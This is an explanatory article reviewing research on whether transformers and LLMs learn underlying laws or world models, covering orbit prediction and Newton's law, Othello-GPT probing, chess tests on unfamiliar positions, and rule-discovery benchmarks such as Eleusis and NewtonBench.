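The researchers then used symbolic regression to find what law, if any, the network's predictions followed. In ordinary regression, someone chooses the form of the equation, such as a straight line, and the computer finds the numbers. Symbolic regression searches for the form as well. A program combines the variables with operations such as multiplication, division and cosine, and keeps adjusting the formulas that fit best. Given forces of 36, 9 and 4 at distances of 1, 2 and 3, it should arrive at 36/r², where r is the distance.

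For this test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems. They applied symbolic regression to its predictions for five samples of systems and got five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), where m₁ is one of the two masses and r is the distance between them. Three of the five formulas don't include distance. The double cosine always lies between 0.54 and 1, so under that formula no force could be twice as strong as another. In the simulated systems, distance alone can change the true force by a factor of almost 20,000. When the researchers applied symbolic regression to the oracle's predictions, they recovered Newton's law for every sample.

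Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The formulas are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because symbolic regression returns a formula even when the predictions follow no simple law. In that case, small differences between samples can change which formula it returns. The oracle shows that the method works on good predictions, but not that its formulas are meaningful when the predictions are bad. It is safer to conclude that the network's predictions did not follow Newton's law, and probably did not follow any short formula.

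There is also a problem with using force as the target. Force equals mass times acceleration, so dividing Newton's law by the planet's mass gives the acceleration:

a = F / m = G M / r²

The planet's own mass cancels out, which is why k in Kepler's third law is the same for every planet. A heavy planet and a light one can follow practically the same path. The simulated orbits therefore contain almost no information about m, and Newton couldn't have used them to work out the strength of the force either.

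But this explains only part of the failure. A network that had learned the rest of the law would still have predicted weaker forces at larger distances, and the scaled forces in our solar system don't depend on the planets' masses. Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each body visibly moves the other. Symbolic regression then gave F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which gets weaker with distance but is still not Newton's law.

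### Models that have read about Newton

Unlike a network trained only on coordinates, LLMs have been trained on text about gravity, so Vafa and colleagues ran a similar force test on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the data in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study*, a commentary on the paper, notes that the resulting force laws had little to do with Newton's, although his law appeared many times in the models' training data.

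All three models can recite the law of gravity, but they failed to apply it when predicting the numbers they were given. Symbolic regression cannot show whether they did not see that the law applied, or saw that it did and then got the arithmetic wrong. The models date from 2025 and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the result is a poor guide to what current LLMs would do.

In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, the computer scientist Pavel Panchekha gave ChatGPT Pro a problem closer to Kepler's own. Panchekha simulated 30 years of observations of a sun, a Mars-like planet and a pole star from an Earth-like planet. The roughly 15,000 readings were about ten times more precise than those Kepler used. Panchekha removed the labels, told the model that the data came from a "nanocircuit" experiment, and asked it to find the simple model behind them.

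After 67 minutes, ChatGPT Pro had not found the ellipses. It had tried adding circular motions together, much as ancient astronomers did, and then described the planet's path as the sum of two circles. This amounts to the planet and the observer both circling the Sun, which is roughly Copernicus's theory. When Panchekha told it that the answer was two ellipses, it worked for another 41 minutes and agreed that the data supported this. This was a single run, and Panchekha suspects that hiding that the readings were angles on a sphere may have made the task too hard. Still, the model got from unlabelled numbers to something like a Sun-centred system, which the small transformer's results give no reason to expect.

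### How the bins spoiled the map

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, tried to explain why the transformer had failed, starting with the bins. Bins 3570 and 3571 are next to each other, but the network represents each bin's token by an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that are random when training starts. Bin 3570 therefore starts out no closer to bin 3571 than to bin 12, and the network has to learn from the orbits that the bins lie along a line.

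Vafa and colleagues had released their trained network, so Liu and colleagues could check how much of this it had learned. They used a linear probe to look for a direction in the embeddings along which the bins follow the same order as in space. The best direction for each coordinate had an R² of about 0.86, but when they plotted a circular orbit using the learned embeddings, it appeared as four blurred clouds, one for each quarter of the circle.

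A network cannot compute 1/r² without an accurate estimate of r. It may still predict the next bin by learning which bins tend to follow others, and this would explain how it predicts orbits so accurately with such a poor map. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network might store a better map in a more complicated form that a linear probe would miss.

To find out what a good map requires, they trained small transformers on simple waves in one dimension. The error in the map followed a regular pattern:

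1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. By this formula, using ten times as many bins requires about 14 times as much data for an equally good map. Embeddings longer than about eight numbers gave no further improvement. With 7,000 bins, even 100 million tokens brought diminishing returns, whereas cutting the number of bins to 128 greatly improved the map.

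This bears on the most obvious objection to the original experiment, which is that the network was too small. The Algorithmic Bridge points out that 109 million parameters is about four orders of magnitude fewer than the largest LLMs have, and that a larger model might succeed where this one failed. It might, but the wave experiments suggest that size alone is not a reliable cure for a map spoiled by bins. (They varied the length of the embeddings and never tested a really large network.)

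The simplest fix is to drop the bins and give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well. Liu and colleagues attributed this to accumulating errors. When the network predicts many steps ahead, it uses its own earlier predictions as input, so small errors grow until the predicted orbit sends the planet into the Sun or off into space. Bins limit this growth by rounding each prediction to one of a fixed set of positions.

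Liu and colleagues solved the problem by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so the network had to learn to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. Networks trained this way on plain coordinates beat the best networks trained on binned coordinates at every dataset size they tried.

### A hundred steps back, or two

Fixing the map was not enough to produce Newton's mechanics. The improved network predicted orbits accurately, but Liu and colleagues used linear probes on its internal activity and found that it represented ellipses much more precisely than forces.

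They then changed how far back the network could look. In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's next position depends only on where it is now and where it was a moment ago. For a short time step Δt, this is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2 r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) Δt²

where r now stands for the position as a pair of coordinates and a for the acceleration. The first two terms carry the planet on in a straight line at the same speed. The last term is the correction for gravity.

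For example, a planet might move in a circle of radius 1 around a sun at (0, 0), in units where GM = 1, with time steps of 0.2. One step ago it was at (0.980, −0.199), and it is now at (1, 0). Without gravity, its next position would be (1.020, 0.199). Gravity accelerates it towards the sun at a rate of 1, which shifts that position by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199). This is the correct position on the circle to three decimal places. The calculation needs only the last two positions and the acceleration, so if a network is given only two positions, training strongly favours computing the force.

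A network that can see 100 positions has another option. It can fit an ellipse to all of them and continue along the curve. Liu and colleagues trained networks with different windows and probed them for the ellipse's dimensions and orientation, and for the strength and direction of the force. These are the approximate R² values:

| Positions the network can see | Ellipse | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.9 |
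| 2 | 0.9 | 0.999 |

An R² of 0.9 leaves about a hundred times as much of the variation unexplained as an R² of 0.999. With the long window, the network fits curves to the orbits, as Kepler did, while with the short window it encodes the force, as Newton's account requires.

The long window also gave better predictions. Fitting an ellipse to 100 positions reduces the effect of noise in any one of them, whereas the step-by-step method carries each error into the next step. This counts against the hope that prediction alone leads to understanding. Training rewards accurate predictions, and Kepler's method was more accurate on these orbits, so training did not favour Newton's method when a network could use either. The researchers got a network to use force by shortening the window.

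Liu and colleagues describe the short window as a general assumption that the future depends on the immediate past, which is much weaker than building in the law of gravity. (Vafa and colleagues note that an earlier network recovered Newton's law from orbits, but its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion.) However, Liu and colleagues chose a window of two positions because they knew Newton's equation requires two. Someone studying an unknown system would have to try many windows, and would choose the long one if they judged by predictive accuracy.

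Liu and colleagues also used an easier version of the problem. Every orbit went around the same sun, with GM fixed at 1, so the force depended only on distance and the network never had to work out a mass. The network encoded how the pull of one particular sun weakens with distance, which is much narrower than a law for any two bodies. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has the mechanism would cope with situations very different from its training data. Their probes don't test this, or whether the network would use the force when it learned a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues asked.

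The reply shows that a transformer with suitable inputs and a short context window can come to encode gravitational force without anyone telling it what force is. That rules out the most sweeping reading of the original result, such as The Algorithmic Bridge's conclusion that models are "inherently ill-equipped" to recover world models. Vafa's own claim was more modest. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, he explains that the team was asking whether AI models had made the leap from predictions to world models, not whether they could.

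### Whether the network uses what it encodes

A probe can find a quantity inside a network that plays little part in the network's predictions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied a related problem in AI systems that learn to control simulated machines, such as a cart balancing a pole. These systems use a model that encodes the machine's current state and predicts the next one from learned dynamics. The researchers call the model faithful if its encoding preserves the full state and if predicting a step from the encoded state gives the same result as running the machine for that step and encoding its new state.

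One demonstration used a planning system with a perfect encoding of the state and errors only in the dynamics, the rules for how the state changes. Probes still recovered the state perfectly, but the system performed worse. A probe for the state therefore cannot show whether a model has the right dynamics.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also found the opposite mismatch, in which systems perform well despite learning the dynamics poorly. Two well-known systems that learned from images earned high rewards even though their predictions went wrong after a few steps. When the researchers removed the parts of one system that were trained to maximise reward and planned with its learned dynamics alone, performance dropped sharply on two of the three tasks, so those parts had been compensating for the faulty dynamics. Like the orbit transformer, these systems, which are not LLMs, did well on the task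 their designers set while getting the underlying physics wrong.

The force is part of the dynamics, so finding it encoded in the orbit networks is more informative than finding a position. A stronger test would change the encoded force and check whether the predicted path bends by the right amount.

The inductive bias probe avoids this difficulty because it tests what the network does, but it requires fine-tuning, which alters the network. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that invasive adaptation such as fine-tuning corrupts the physics a model has learned. If so, a network might fail the force test because fine-tuning damaged something it had learned. Othello tests by Vafa and colleagues partly answer this objection, because the transformer's scores changed little when they varied the amount of fine-tuning from 10 steps to 500.

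Both methods require the researcher to know the answer already. Vafa and colleagues had to specify the Newtonian state before they could check whether the network followed it, and Liu and colleagues could look for force only because physicists already had the concept. A network trained on data from an unexplained system might encode a useful new quantity, but researchers wouldn't know to probe for it. Liu and colleagues suggest using a second network or symbolic regression to search the first network's activity for simple relationships without human guidance. They consider it still difficult to extract clean laws this way.

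Newton also had much more to work with than the positions of planets, including a theory of motion developed partly from objects on Earth. The orbit networks received data only about orbits, so even the one that encoded force most precisely had no data on falling objects to connect that force with.

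## What do Othello and chess show about recall and understanding?

Othello and chess have no hidden quantities, whereas almost nothing about a planet's mass can be inferred from its orbit. The rules are exact, a short program can work out the position after any list of moves, and researchers can generate as many new positions as they like. If a model answers correctly about a position no one has ever recorded, it has not simply recalled the answer.

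Othello is simpler than chess. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the middle. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. If Black has a disc on C4 and White has discs on D4 and E4, Black can play F4 and turn both white discs black. Because discs keep changing colour, a list of moves does not directly show who holds which square.

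### A board nobody described

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The network received only the names of the squares played, each as one token. It had no information about colours, rules or the grid the squares formed. In games outside its training data, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network.

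To check for memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the copy's error rate was still only 0.02%, so recall of whole games cannot explain the result.

They then looked for a representation of the board inside the network using probes, small classifiers that predicted from its internal activity whether a given square was empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% on an untrained network, so most of this information came from training.

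To check that the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activity until the probe showed a board with one disc changed, then let the network finish its calculation. Its predictions now matched the legal moves on the altered board, with an average of 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 if the change had made no difference. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach, for which no training game could have supplied the answers.

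### Mine and yours

The probes that worked for Li and colleagues were small neural networks. Simpler linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, which suggested that Othello-GPT encoded the board in a complicated way. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the difficulty came from classifying discs as black or white. When linear probes instead classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%.

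Encoding discs as "mine" and "yours" suits Othello because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players, so the network needs only one version of it rather than separate versions for black and white. The discovery also made intervention much easier, because Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner, or remove the disc, by adding a single vector to the network's activity.

Negative results from probes can also mislead, because a probe tests only for the description that researchers chose. Li and colleagues looked for the board as people usually describe it, and the network's code appeared simple only after someone thought of a different description. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

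However, Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. When few squares are empty, most of them may be legal, so the network can often get the moves right by a shortcut that doesn't need the complete board.

### One rule or a thousand patterns

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (jylin04 and colleagues, 2024), a report on the forum LessWrong, found that the network works out the board and the legal moves using many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule is roughly that if a player has just taken A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. The rule misfires when the player already owned B4 or C4, because there may have been no line of opposing pieces to trap, and later layers correct the mistake.

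Some individual nodes in the network respond to particular arrangements of discs that make a move legal. Othello has 1,036 of these arrangements, for example an empty square followed by two of the opponent's discs and then one of the player's own. Nodes in three of the network's eight layers detected 75% of them almost perfectly. Other nodes responded mainly to how far the game had gone, which helps predict legal moves because corners are rarely playable early on.

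The researchers' best guess was that the network has only such rules, though they could not rule out that it also has a single compact algorithm. "Heuristic" is the right word for the rule about A4, which is sometimes wrong. It fits the 1,036 arrangements less well, because a complete list of them is the rule for legal moves written out case by case, and it works on every possible board of that size. The list is just much longer than a general rule. A person who understands "a line of their discs with mine at the end" can play on a 10 × 10 board immediately, while a network with a separate detector for each case would need new detectors.

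Commenters on the report doubted that a transformer of this size could track the board without heuristics. The obvious method is to update the board after each move, which can take up to 60 steps in sequence, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers. One commenter also pointed out that an ordinary program for checking legal moves would look like a mass of unrelated local tests if it ran all its checks at once. The heuristics therefore show how this network calculates, but they are weak evidence that it has failed to model the game.

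### Using the board for something else

Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network trained on Othello games uses the state of the board when it learns a new task. Their transformer was pre-trained on 20 million games, and its top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. They then applied their inductive bias probe, fine-tuning the transformer on 100 labelled sequences of moves. It scored 0.703 for treating identical boards alike and 0.624 for telling different boards apart. A transformer that started from random weights scored 0.708 and 0.843, so pre-training had not improved the first ability and had made the second worse.

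The test sequences partly explain the untrained network's score. They all came from openings that used the same ten moves in different orders, cut off at different points. A network that only registers which squares are occupied can tell many of these boards apart without using the rule that discs change colour.

The pre-trained network's low score comes partly from its tendency, also seen on the row of squares, to treat positions with the same legal moves alike. It scored 0.458 at distinguishing boards that shared their legal moves and 0.625 at distinguishing boards that did not. The researchers also fine-tuned another type of network, Mamba, to reproduce the whole board. It often got some discs wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed the same moves as the true one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network recovers "enough of" the board to calculate legal moves. For example,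 a disc with no empty square in line with it can be either colour without affecting any move, so training doesn't correct a mistake about it.

This does not necessarily contradict the 99.6% accuracy that Nanda and colleagues reported, because their probes learned from 3.5 million games, whereas the fine-tuned network had only 100 examples. Vafa and colleagues also found that pre-training helped when they trained networks to identify which player had more discs. The pre-trained transformer reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the one without pre-training. Having more discs does not determine which moves are legal, so the network must have learned something about the board itself during pre-training.

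### Two sets of rules in one network

A network that had learned only which moves tend to follow which should need a largely separate set of patterns when the rules change. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) tested this by training small transformers on a mixture of ordinary Othello and altered versions. In one version, only the two outermost discs of a trapped line change colour. If Black traps white discs on B1, C1 and D1, all three turn black under the ordinary rules, but C1 stays white under the altered rule.

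The networks used a shared internal board for both games. Interventions designed for ordinary Othello worked almost as well when the network was playing the altered game. Where the games differed, a small circuit in the middle layers determined which rules the network applied. Researchers could steer this circuit before any move had revealed which game was being played. Among moves legal in only one of the games, steering towards the altered rules cut the probability given to ordinary Othello's moves from 48% to 1%, while steering towards the ordinary rules raised it to 68%.

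They also trained a network on both ordinary Othello and a version with scrambled square names. The network's internal codes for the two boards looked unrelated, but a single rotation aligned them with a similarity of 0.98 (random codes reached 0.68 after the same procedure). The code for the board therefore does not depend on which tokens name the squares.

This is good evidence of shared structure, but not of adapting to a new rule. The networks had 20 million training games for each version, and nobody tested whether they could apply a rule explained to them. LLMs can at least attempt that task, because they can process a written explanation.

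### Chess positions that nobody has played

An LLM's training data includes the rules of chess many times over, along with a great many games. Nobody outside the company that trained it knows exactly which games, but researchers can still test the model on positions it hasn't seen. Players have analysed the common openings exhaustively, but about 10⁴³ positions are possible, so a game soon reaches one that has never been played before.

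Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, made three sets of 500 positions. The familiar ones had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. For the second set, they played ten random moves for each side from the start and kept positions that were not in the database. For the third, they put the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. They gave each model the position as text and asked for the best move. These are the percentages of answers that were legal:

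| Model | Familiar openings | After random moves | Randomly placed pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 37.2% | 17.6% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o | 85.6% | 72.0% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 97.0% | 79.0% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 100% | 100% | 87.6% |

The rules are the same in all three columns, so a player who simply applied them should have no more trouble with legality on the right than on the left. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning at its lowest setting, showed the same decline. Gemini's illegal moves rose from 0.2% in the familiar openings to 51.6% with randomly placed pieces, and Claude's from 2.2% to 72.0%. (Claude's figure is partly an artefact, because 40% of its answers in the last set hit a length limit.)

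The quality of the moves fell too. The researchers used the chess program Stockfish to measure how much each move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn, and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost an average of 56 per move in familiar openings and 838 with random pieces. In the third set, no GPT model without substantial reasoning beat a player choosing legal moves at random, even when the researchers left out illegal moves.

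With moderate reasoning, GPT-5's average losses fell to 9 in the familiar openings and 287 with random pieces. It wrote about 17,000 tokens in the unfamiliar positions, compared with 3,400 in the familiar ones. Pleiss and colleagues note that the proportional gain per token was smallest in the unfamiliar positions, and suggest that written reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation.

The paper's own figures suggest instead that the model was calculating. Reasoning raised the share of legal moves with random pieces from 35% to 88%, and there is almost nothing in those positions to recall. A lower gain per token would also be expected if the model was calculating, because harder positions take more working out.

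The random positions also differ from the openings in more than familiarity. The player to move was in check in 54% of them, compared with 0.4% of the openings, and a player in check may only make a move that ends it. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 21.9% of the random positions with check but only 0.9% of those without. The weaker models' decline persisted without check, though it was smaller. Pleiss and colleagues also did not compare the models with humans. They cite a study in which both novices and experts had error rates below 1% when spotting checks in an unfamiliar notation, but spotting a check is much simpler than finding a legal move on a strange board.

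So familiarity matters a great deal when a model answers at once, and much less when it can reason. Other tests support the claim about immediate answers. *LLM CHESS* (2025) reports that many models could not consistently beat an opponent who moved at random. In *ChessArena* (2025), models playing blindfold were poor at reconstructing the board, a task close to what Othello-GPT does with far fewer parameters. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested.

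### A chess network on impossible boards

A network trained on chess moves can still follow the rules on boards unlike those in its training data. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on more than 500 million positions and Stockfish's choice of move in each. They removed from the training data every position where a player had more pieces of a kind than at the start of a game, such as three white queens, then tested the network on such positions.

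The model's moves were always legal on ordinary positions, 97.2% legal on boards with extra pieces, and 90.2% legal on an extreme set with up to 15 white knights. In a set of puzzles with unfamiliar combinations of pieces, its only illegal moves came from moving a piece that was shielding its king. GPT-5 with reasoning failed mostly when in check, so both models had trouble with the rule protecting the king, which depends on pieces elsewhere on the board.

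Good play transferred less well than legal play. The network chose Stockfish's preferred move in 70.5% of ordinary puzzles and 67.7% of unfamiliar ones, but in only 2% of the positions full of knights. It also played Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. About 96% of its moves were legal, and it won 107 of 500 games against weakened chess programs, but it finished last in the tournament. The Horde result is weak evidence about whether the network could use a new rule, because its only input was the position, so it could not learn that the aim of the game had changed.

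Mészáros and colleagues' network applied the rules of chess to unusual boards far more reliably than the LLMs that answered with little reasoning. The most likely reason is that it had more practice, since it was trained only on chess.

### Games with new rules

An LLM can read a description of a game it has never met and try to follow it. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026), models received game descriptions with the familiar names disguised and had to work out the state of the game after five moves. The games included altered versions of checkers. These are the success rates for three models from 2025:

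| Game | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 85% | 40% | 25% |
| Checkers in which players must jump | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| Checkers on a small board | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Checkers on a tiny board | 0% | 5% | 25% |
| Chess | 10% | 25% | 15% |

A smaller board should not make the rules harder to follow, so the two Gemini models may have collapsed on the small boards because they recognised checkers and reverted to the usual board. Recall cannot be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-OSS did about as well on the small boards as on the normal one, and all three models did badly at chess, the most thoroughly documented game in the table. Many of the failures were also near misses. Gemini 2.5 Pro's chess positions overlapped with the correct ones by 0.915 on a scale where 1 is identical, but one misplaced piece makes an answer wrong.

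Models may recognise a disguised game, so disguising it does not necessarily make it new to them. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) gave models several disguised forms of tic-tac-toe. One replaced X and O with B and W and left out the name, and others changed how the game looked more thoroughly. Performance mostly stayed the same, and the summaries of the models' reasoning often named the hidden game. The paper takes this as evidence that the models reason when they make a decision instead of matching the surface of the question. That is partly fair, since the models had to recognise the game, but they could then use everything they had read about tic-tac-toe.

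### Where recall and the rule disagree

A test separates application from recall only where the two give different answers. Suppose a chess knight moves three squares in one direction and one to the side, rather than two and one. From its starting square on b1, it can go to a4 or c4 instead of a3 or c3. A model that answers c3 has recalled the usual rule, and one that answers c4 has followed the new one. Most other moves in the game are the same under both rules, so they can't be used to tell recall from application.

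Average scores can therefore hide the difference. When Chawla and colleagues disabled the circuit that chose between their two versions of Othello, the probability the network gave to legal moves fell only from 99.9% to 96.4%, so a test that counted legal moves would have shown little change. But the probability it gave to moves that were legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1.15%.

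The changed positions also need to be as hard as the ordinary ones. Pleiss and colleagues suggest testing people on the same boards and using rare positions that match familiar ones in material and number of legal moves. Matching how often the player is in check would remove the largest known distortion in their results. Models should have room to reason, because a wrong answer given at once could mean either that the model doesn't know a rule or that it had no time to apply it. *Game Arena* (2026), which runs chess matches between LLMs without giving them a list of legal moves, has a separate mode intended to reduce reliance on narrow openings. This mode makes recall of opening moves less useful, but it still uses the ordinary rules of chess.

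Even the altered knight is not new, since composers of chess problems have long used the piece, which they call a camel. A safer test would invent a rule and collect the models' answers before anyone publishes it. A model that played well under that rule, in positions where the familiar move was wrong, would be applying a rule it had been told but could not have recalled from training.

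## Can a model work out unknown rules by experiment?

A model that plays chess by an invented rule is given the rule, but scientists have to work out the rules they study. They propose a rule that would explain what they have seen, choose an experiment that could prove it wrong, revise the rule when the result disagrees, and eventually decide that they know enough to publish. A guessing game can test all of these steps. The experimenter picks a secret rule, and the model performs experiments until it can name the rule. The model may have read about the same rule before, but it cannot have read which rule applies this time.

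### A card game about science

In the 1950s, Robert Abbott designed Eleusis, a card game in which one player invents a secret rule and the others discover it by playing cards. Louapre (2026), in *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, turned it into a test for a single player. The model holds 12 cards and plays one per turn. A card that obeys the rule joins a line of accepted cards, and any other card goes to one side. Each turn, the model also gives its best hypothesis and its confidence from 0 to 10, and it may make a formal guess. A round lasts at most 30 turns, and a correct guess earns

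score = 31 − (turns taken) − 2 × (wrong guesses)

A turn's delay therefore costs one point and a wrong guess costs two.

In Louapre's example round, the secret rule is that colours must alternate, and the line starts with 5♠. The table compares this rule with a plausible but wrong one, "odd ranks only" (a jack counts as 11 and a queen as 12).

| Turn | Card | Result | Prediction of "colours alternate" | Prediction of "odd ranks only" |
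|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | J♥ | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| 2 | J♠ | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| 3 | 10♣ | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| 4 | A♦ | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| 5 | Q♥ | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| 6 | 2♦ | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| 7 | 6♣ | accepted | accepted | rejected |

The six of clubs, on turn 7, is the first experiment to separate the two rules, because both predict all six earlier results. A player who had that card in hand on turn 2 could have told the rules apart five turns earlier. The model submits its guess along with its card, so it can first use the result of turn 7 on turn 8, for 23 points. If it had already guessed "odd ranks only", it would get 21. If it waited until turn 12 to be sure, it would get 19.

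Louapre checks guesses by simulation. An LLM translates each guess into code, and a program tests whether the code accepts the same cards as the true rule in 100 random continuations of the round. A guess can therefore count as correct even if it is worded differently from the true rule, or differs from it only in situations that can no longer arise.

Twelve models (counting Gemini 3 Flash twice, at two levels of reasoning) each played 78 rounds, three for each of 26 rules. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average score, 17.0. Kimi K2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, came second with 16.2. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT OSS 20B scored lowest, between 11 and 12. Louapre did not test people, so it is hard to say how good a score of 17 is.

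The models found the rule "only red cards" every time, but found the hardest rule, that ranks must come in pairs, in only 8% of rounds. In one round with this rule, Haiku's hypothesis combined the right rule with extra conditions on which positions needed spades or diamonds and how often each rank could appear. Several models tended to propose overcomplicated rules, although they were told in the prompt that the rules were usually simple.

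Models also averaged 25 points on "only spades" but 20 on "no spades", and Louapre suggests this may reflect a bias. The scoring may explain some of the difference. Once the line contains only spades, "same suit as the previous card" accepts exactly the same cards as "only spades", so the model has more ways to be right than it does with "no spades", which has no equivalent rule of this kind.

### Finding the rule and deciding to guess

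GPT-5.2 found the rule in 95% of rounds, more than any other model, yet scored only about 15. It made only 0.28 wrong guesses per round, but after reaching the correct rule it waited an average of 3.5 turns before guessing. Haiku and DeepSeek R1 instead lost points by guessing too soon. A model's skill at finding rules therefore does not determine how readily it guesses.

To separate the two, Louapre recalculated the scores as if every hypothesis counted as a guess and wrong guesses carried no penalty. Opus 4.5's score rose from 17.0 to 20.5. The other models' gains ranged from less than 3 points to more than 4, but their ranking did not change much. This suggests that most of the difference between models comes from their ability to find the rule, so Louapre's claim that their "scientist personalities" matter almost as much seems too strong.

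Guessing now saves one point if the model's hypothesis is right and loses two if it is wrong, so guessing is worthwhile on average only when the hypothesis has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. Most models waited until they reported a confidence of at least 8 out of 10, which would be too cautious if their confidence were accurate, but all the models were overconfident. When they reported 80%, their hypotheses were often right only about 20% of the time, and at that rate a guess loses 1.4 points on average.

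Louapre's counting method probably exaggerates the models' overconfidence. A correct guess ends the round and so counts only once, while a wrong hypothesis kept for many turns can count as a failure on each one.

### Ten rules about lists of numbers

An earlier pilot study, *Numberwang*, used lists of whole numbers instead of cards. In December 2024, it tested 11 models, giving each one three lists that obeyed a hidden rule. In each of up to 19 rounds, the model could then propose five more lists and learn which ones obeyed the rule. One model was given [3, 3, 6, 9, 9, 18], [7, 7, 14, 21] and [4, 4, 8]. These fit the rule that each number after the first either repeats the one before it or is the sum of the two before it.

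The models solved 11% of the problems on average. Claude 3.6 Sonnet solved four of the ten, OpenAI's o1-preview solved three, and the other nine models each solved one or none. In about a quarter of cases, mostly with smaller models, the output was not in the required format, an error unrelated to the ability to find rules.

Apart from such errors, the main problem was confirmation bias. The models mostly tested lists that they expected to pass, although the prompt told them to try to prove themselves wrong. The psychologist Peter Wason found the same habit in people in 1960. Someone told that 2, 4, 6 fits a rule may suspect that the numbers must go up by two, test 8, 10, 12, and get a yes. But Wason's rule was only that the numbers must increase. Every list that goes up by two also obeys that rule, so such tests can never expose the mistake. Testing a list like 1, 2, 9 would expose it, because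 that list passes without going up by two. Only about 20% of Wason's participants solved the problem, though his example was deliberately misleading.

When a result contradicted a hypothesis, some models added a special case to it instead of dropping it. A model's success sometimes depended on whether one of its first few ideas was close to the true rule.

A model may also have seen a hidden rule, or one like it, in training. The models did unexpectedly well with a rule that halves even numbers and turns an odd number n into 5n + 1. This is a variant of the "hailstone" sequence, a famous puzzle that uses 3n + 1 and is probably described many times in the training data. The pilot was small, with one attempt per rule, and its models are long out of date. Louapre's results from 14 months later suggest that simple rules were no longer an obstacle.

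### Physics with the laws changed

Physics offers a way to make recall actively misleading. Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, altered real laws from 12 areas of physics to make 324 tasks. Suppose, for example, that gravity followed

F = G m M / r³

If gravity weakened with the cube of the distance, doubling the distance would cut the force to an eighth, not a quarter, and a model that answered with Newton's law from memory would be wrong. The model can choose two masses and a distance, measure the force, and repeat this with other values before submitting an equation. Its answer counts as correct if the equation has the right form, whatever the values of the constants. The model measures the law's effect directly in the easiest setting, while in the harder ones the law is one part of a larger simulated system.

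Of the 11 models tested, GPT-5 did best, finding 72.9% of the laws overall but only 29.9% in the hardest setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 65.0% and 13.9%. No other model exceeded 5% in the hardest setting, and the three models without written reasoning stayed below 10% overall.

Adding measurement noise at a level of just 0.0001 reduced GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 13–15%. As the noise increased, the model found fewer correct laws, but its equations predicted the data about as well as before. The orbit networks also made accurate predictions without finding the right law.

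A tool for running code helped the weaker models, which often made arithmetic mistakes, but slightly hurt the stronger ones. GPT-5's score fell from 72.9% to 69.6%. GPT-5-mini used 69% of its code to fit formulas to data and only 2% to test hypotheses. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the tool led strong models to settle too early on a formula that fitted well enough, though they describe their evidence as suggestive.

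*DiscoverPhysics* (2026) criticises benchmarks of this kind because they give the model the relevant variables and so leave out the conceptual part of discovery. Its simulated worlds have unusual force laws. A model places test particles in them, observes their noisy paths, and submits both a law and a written explanation.

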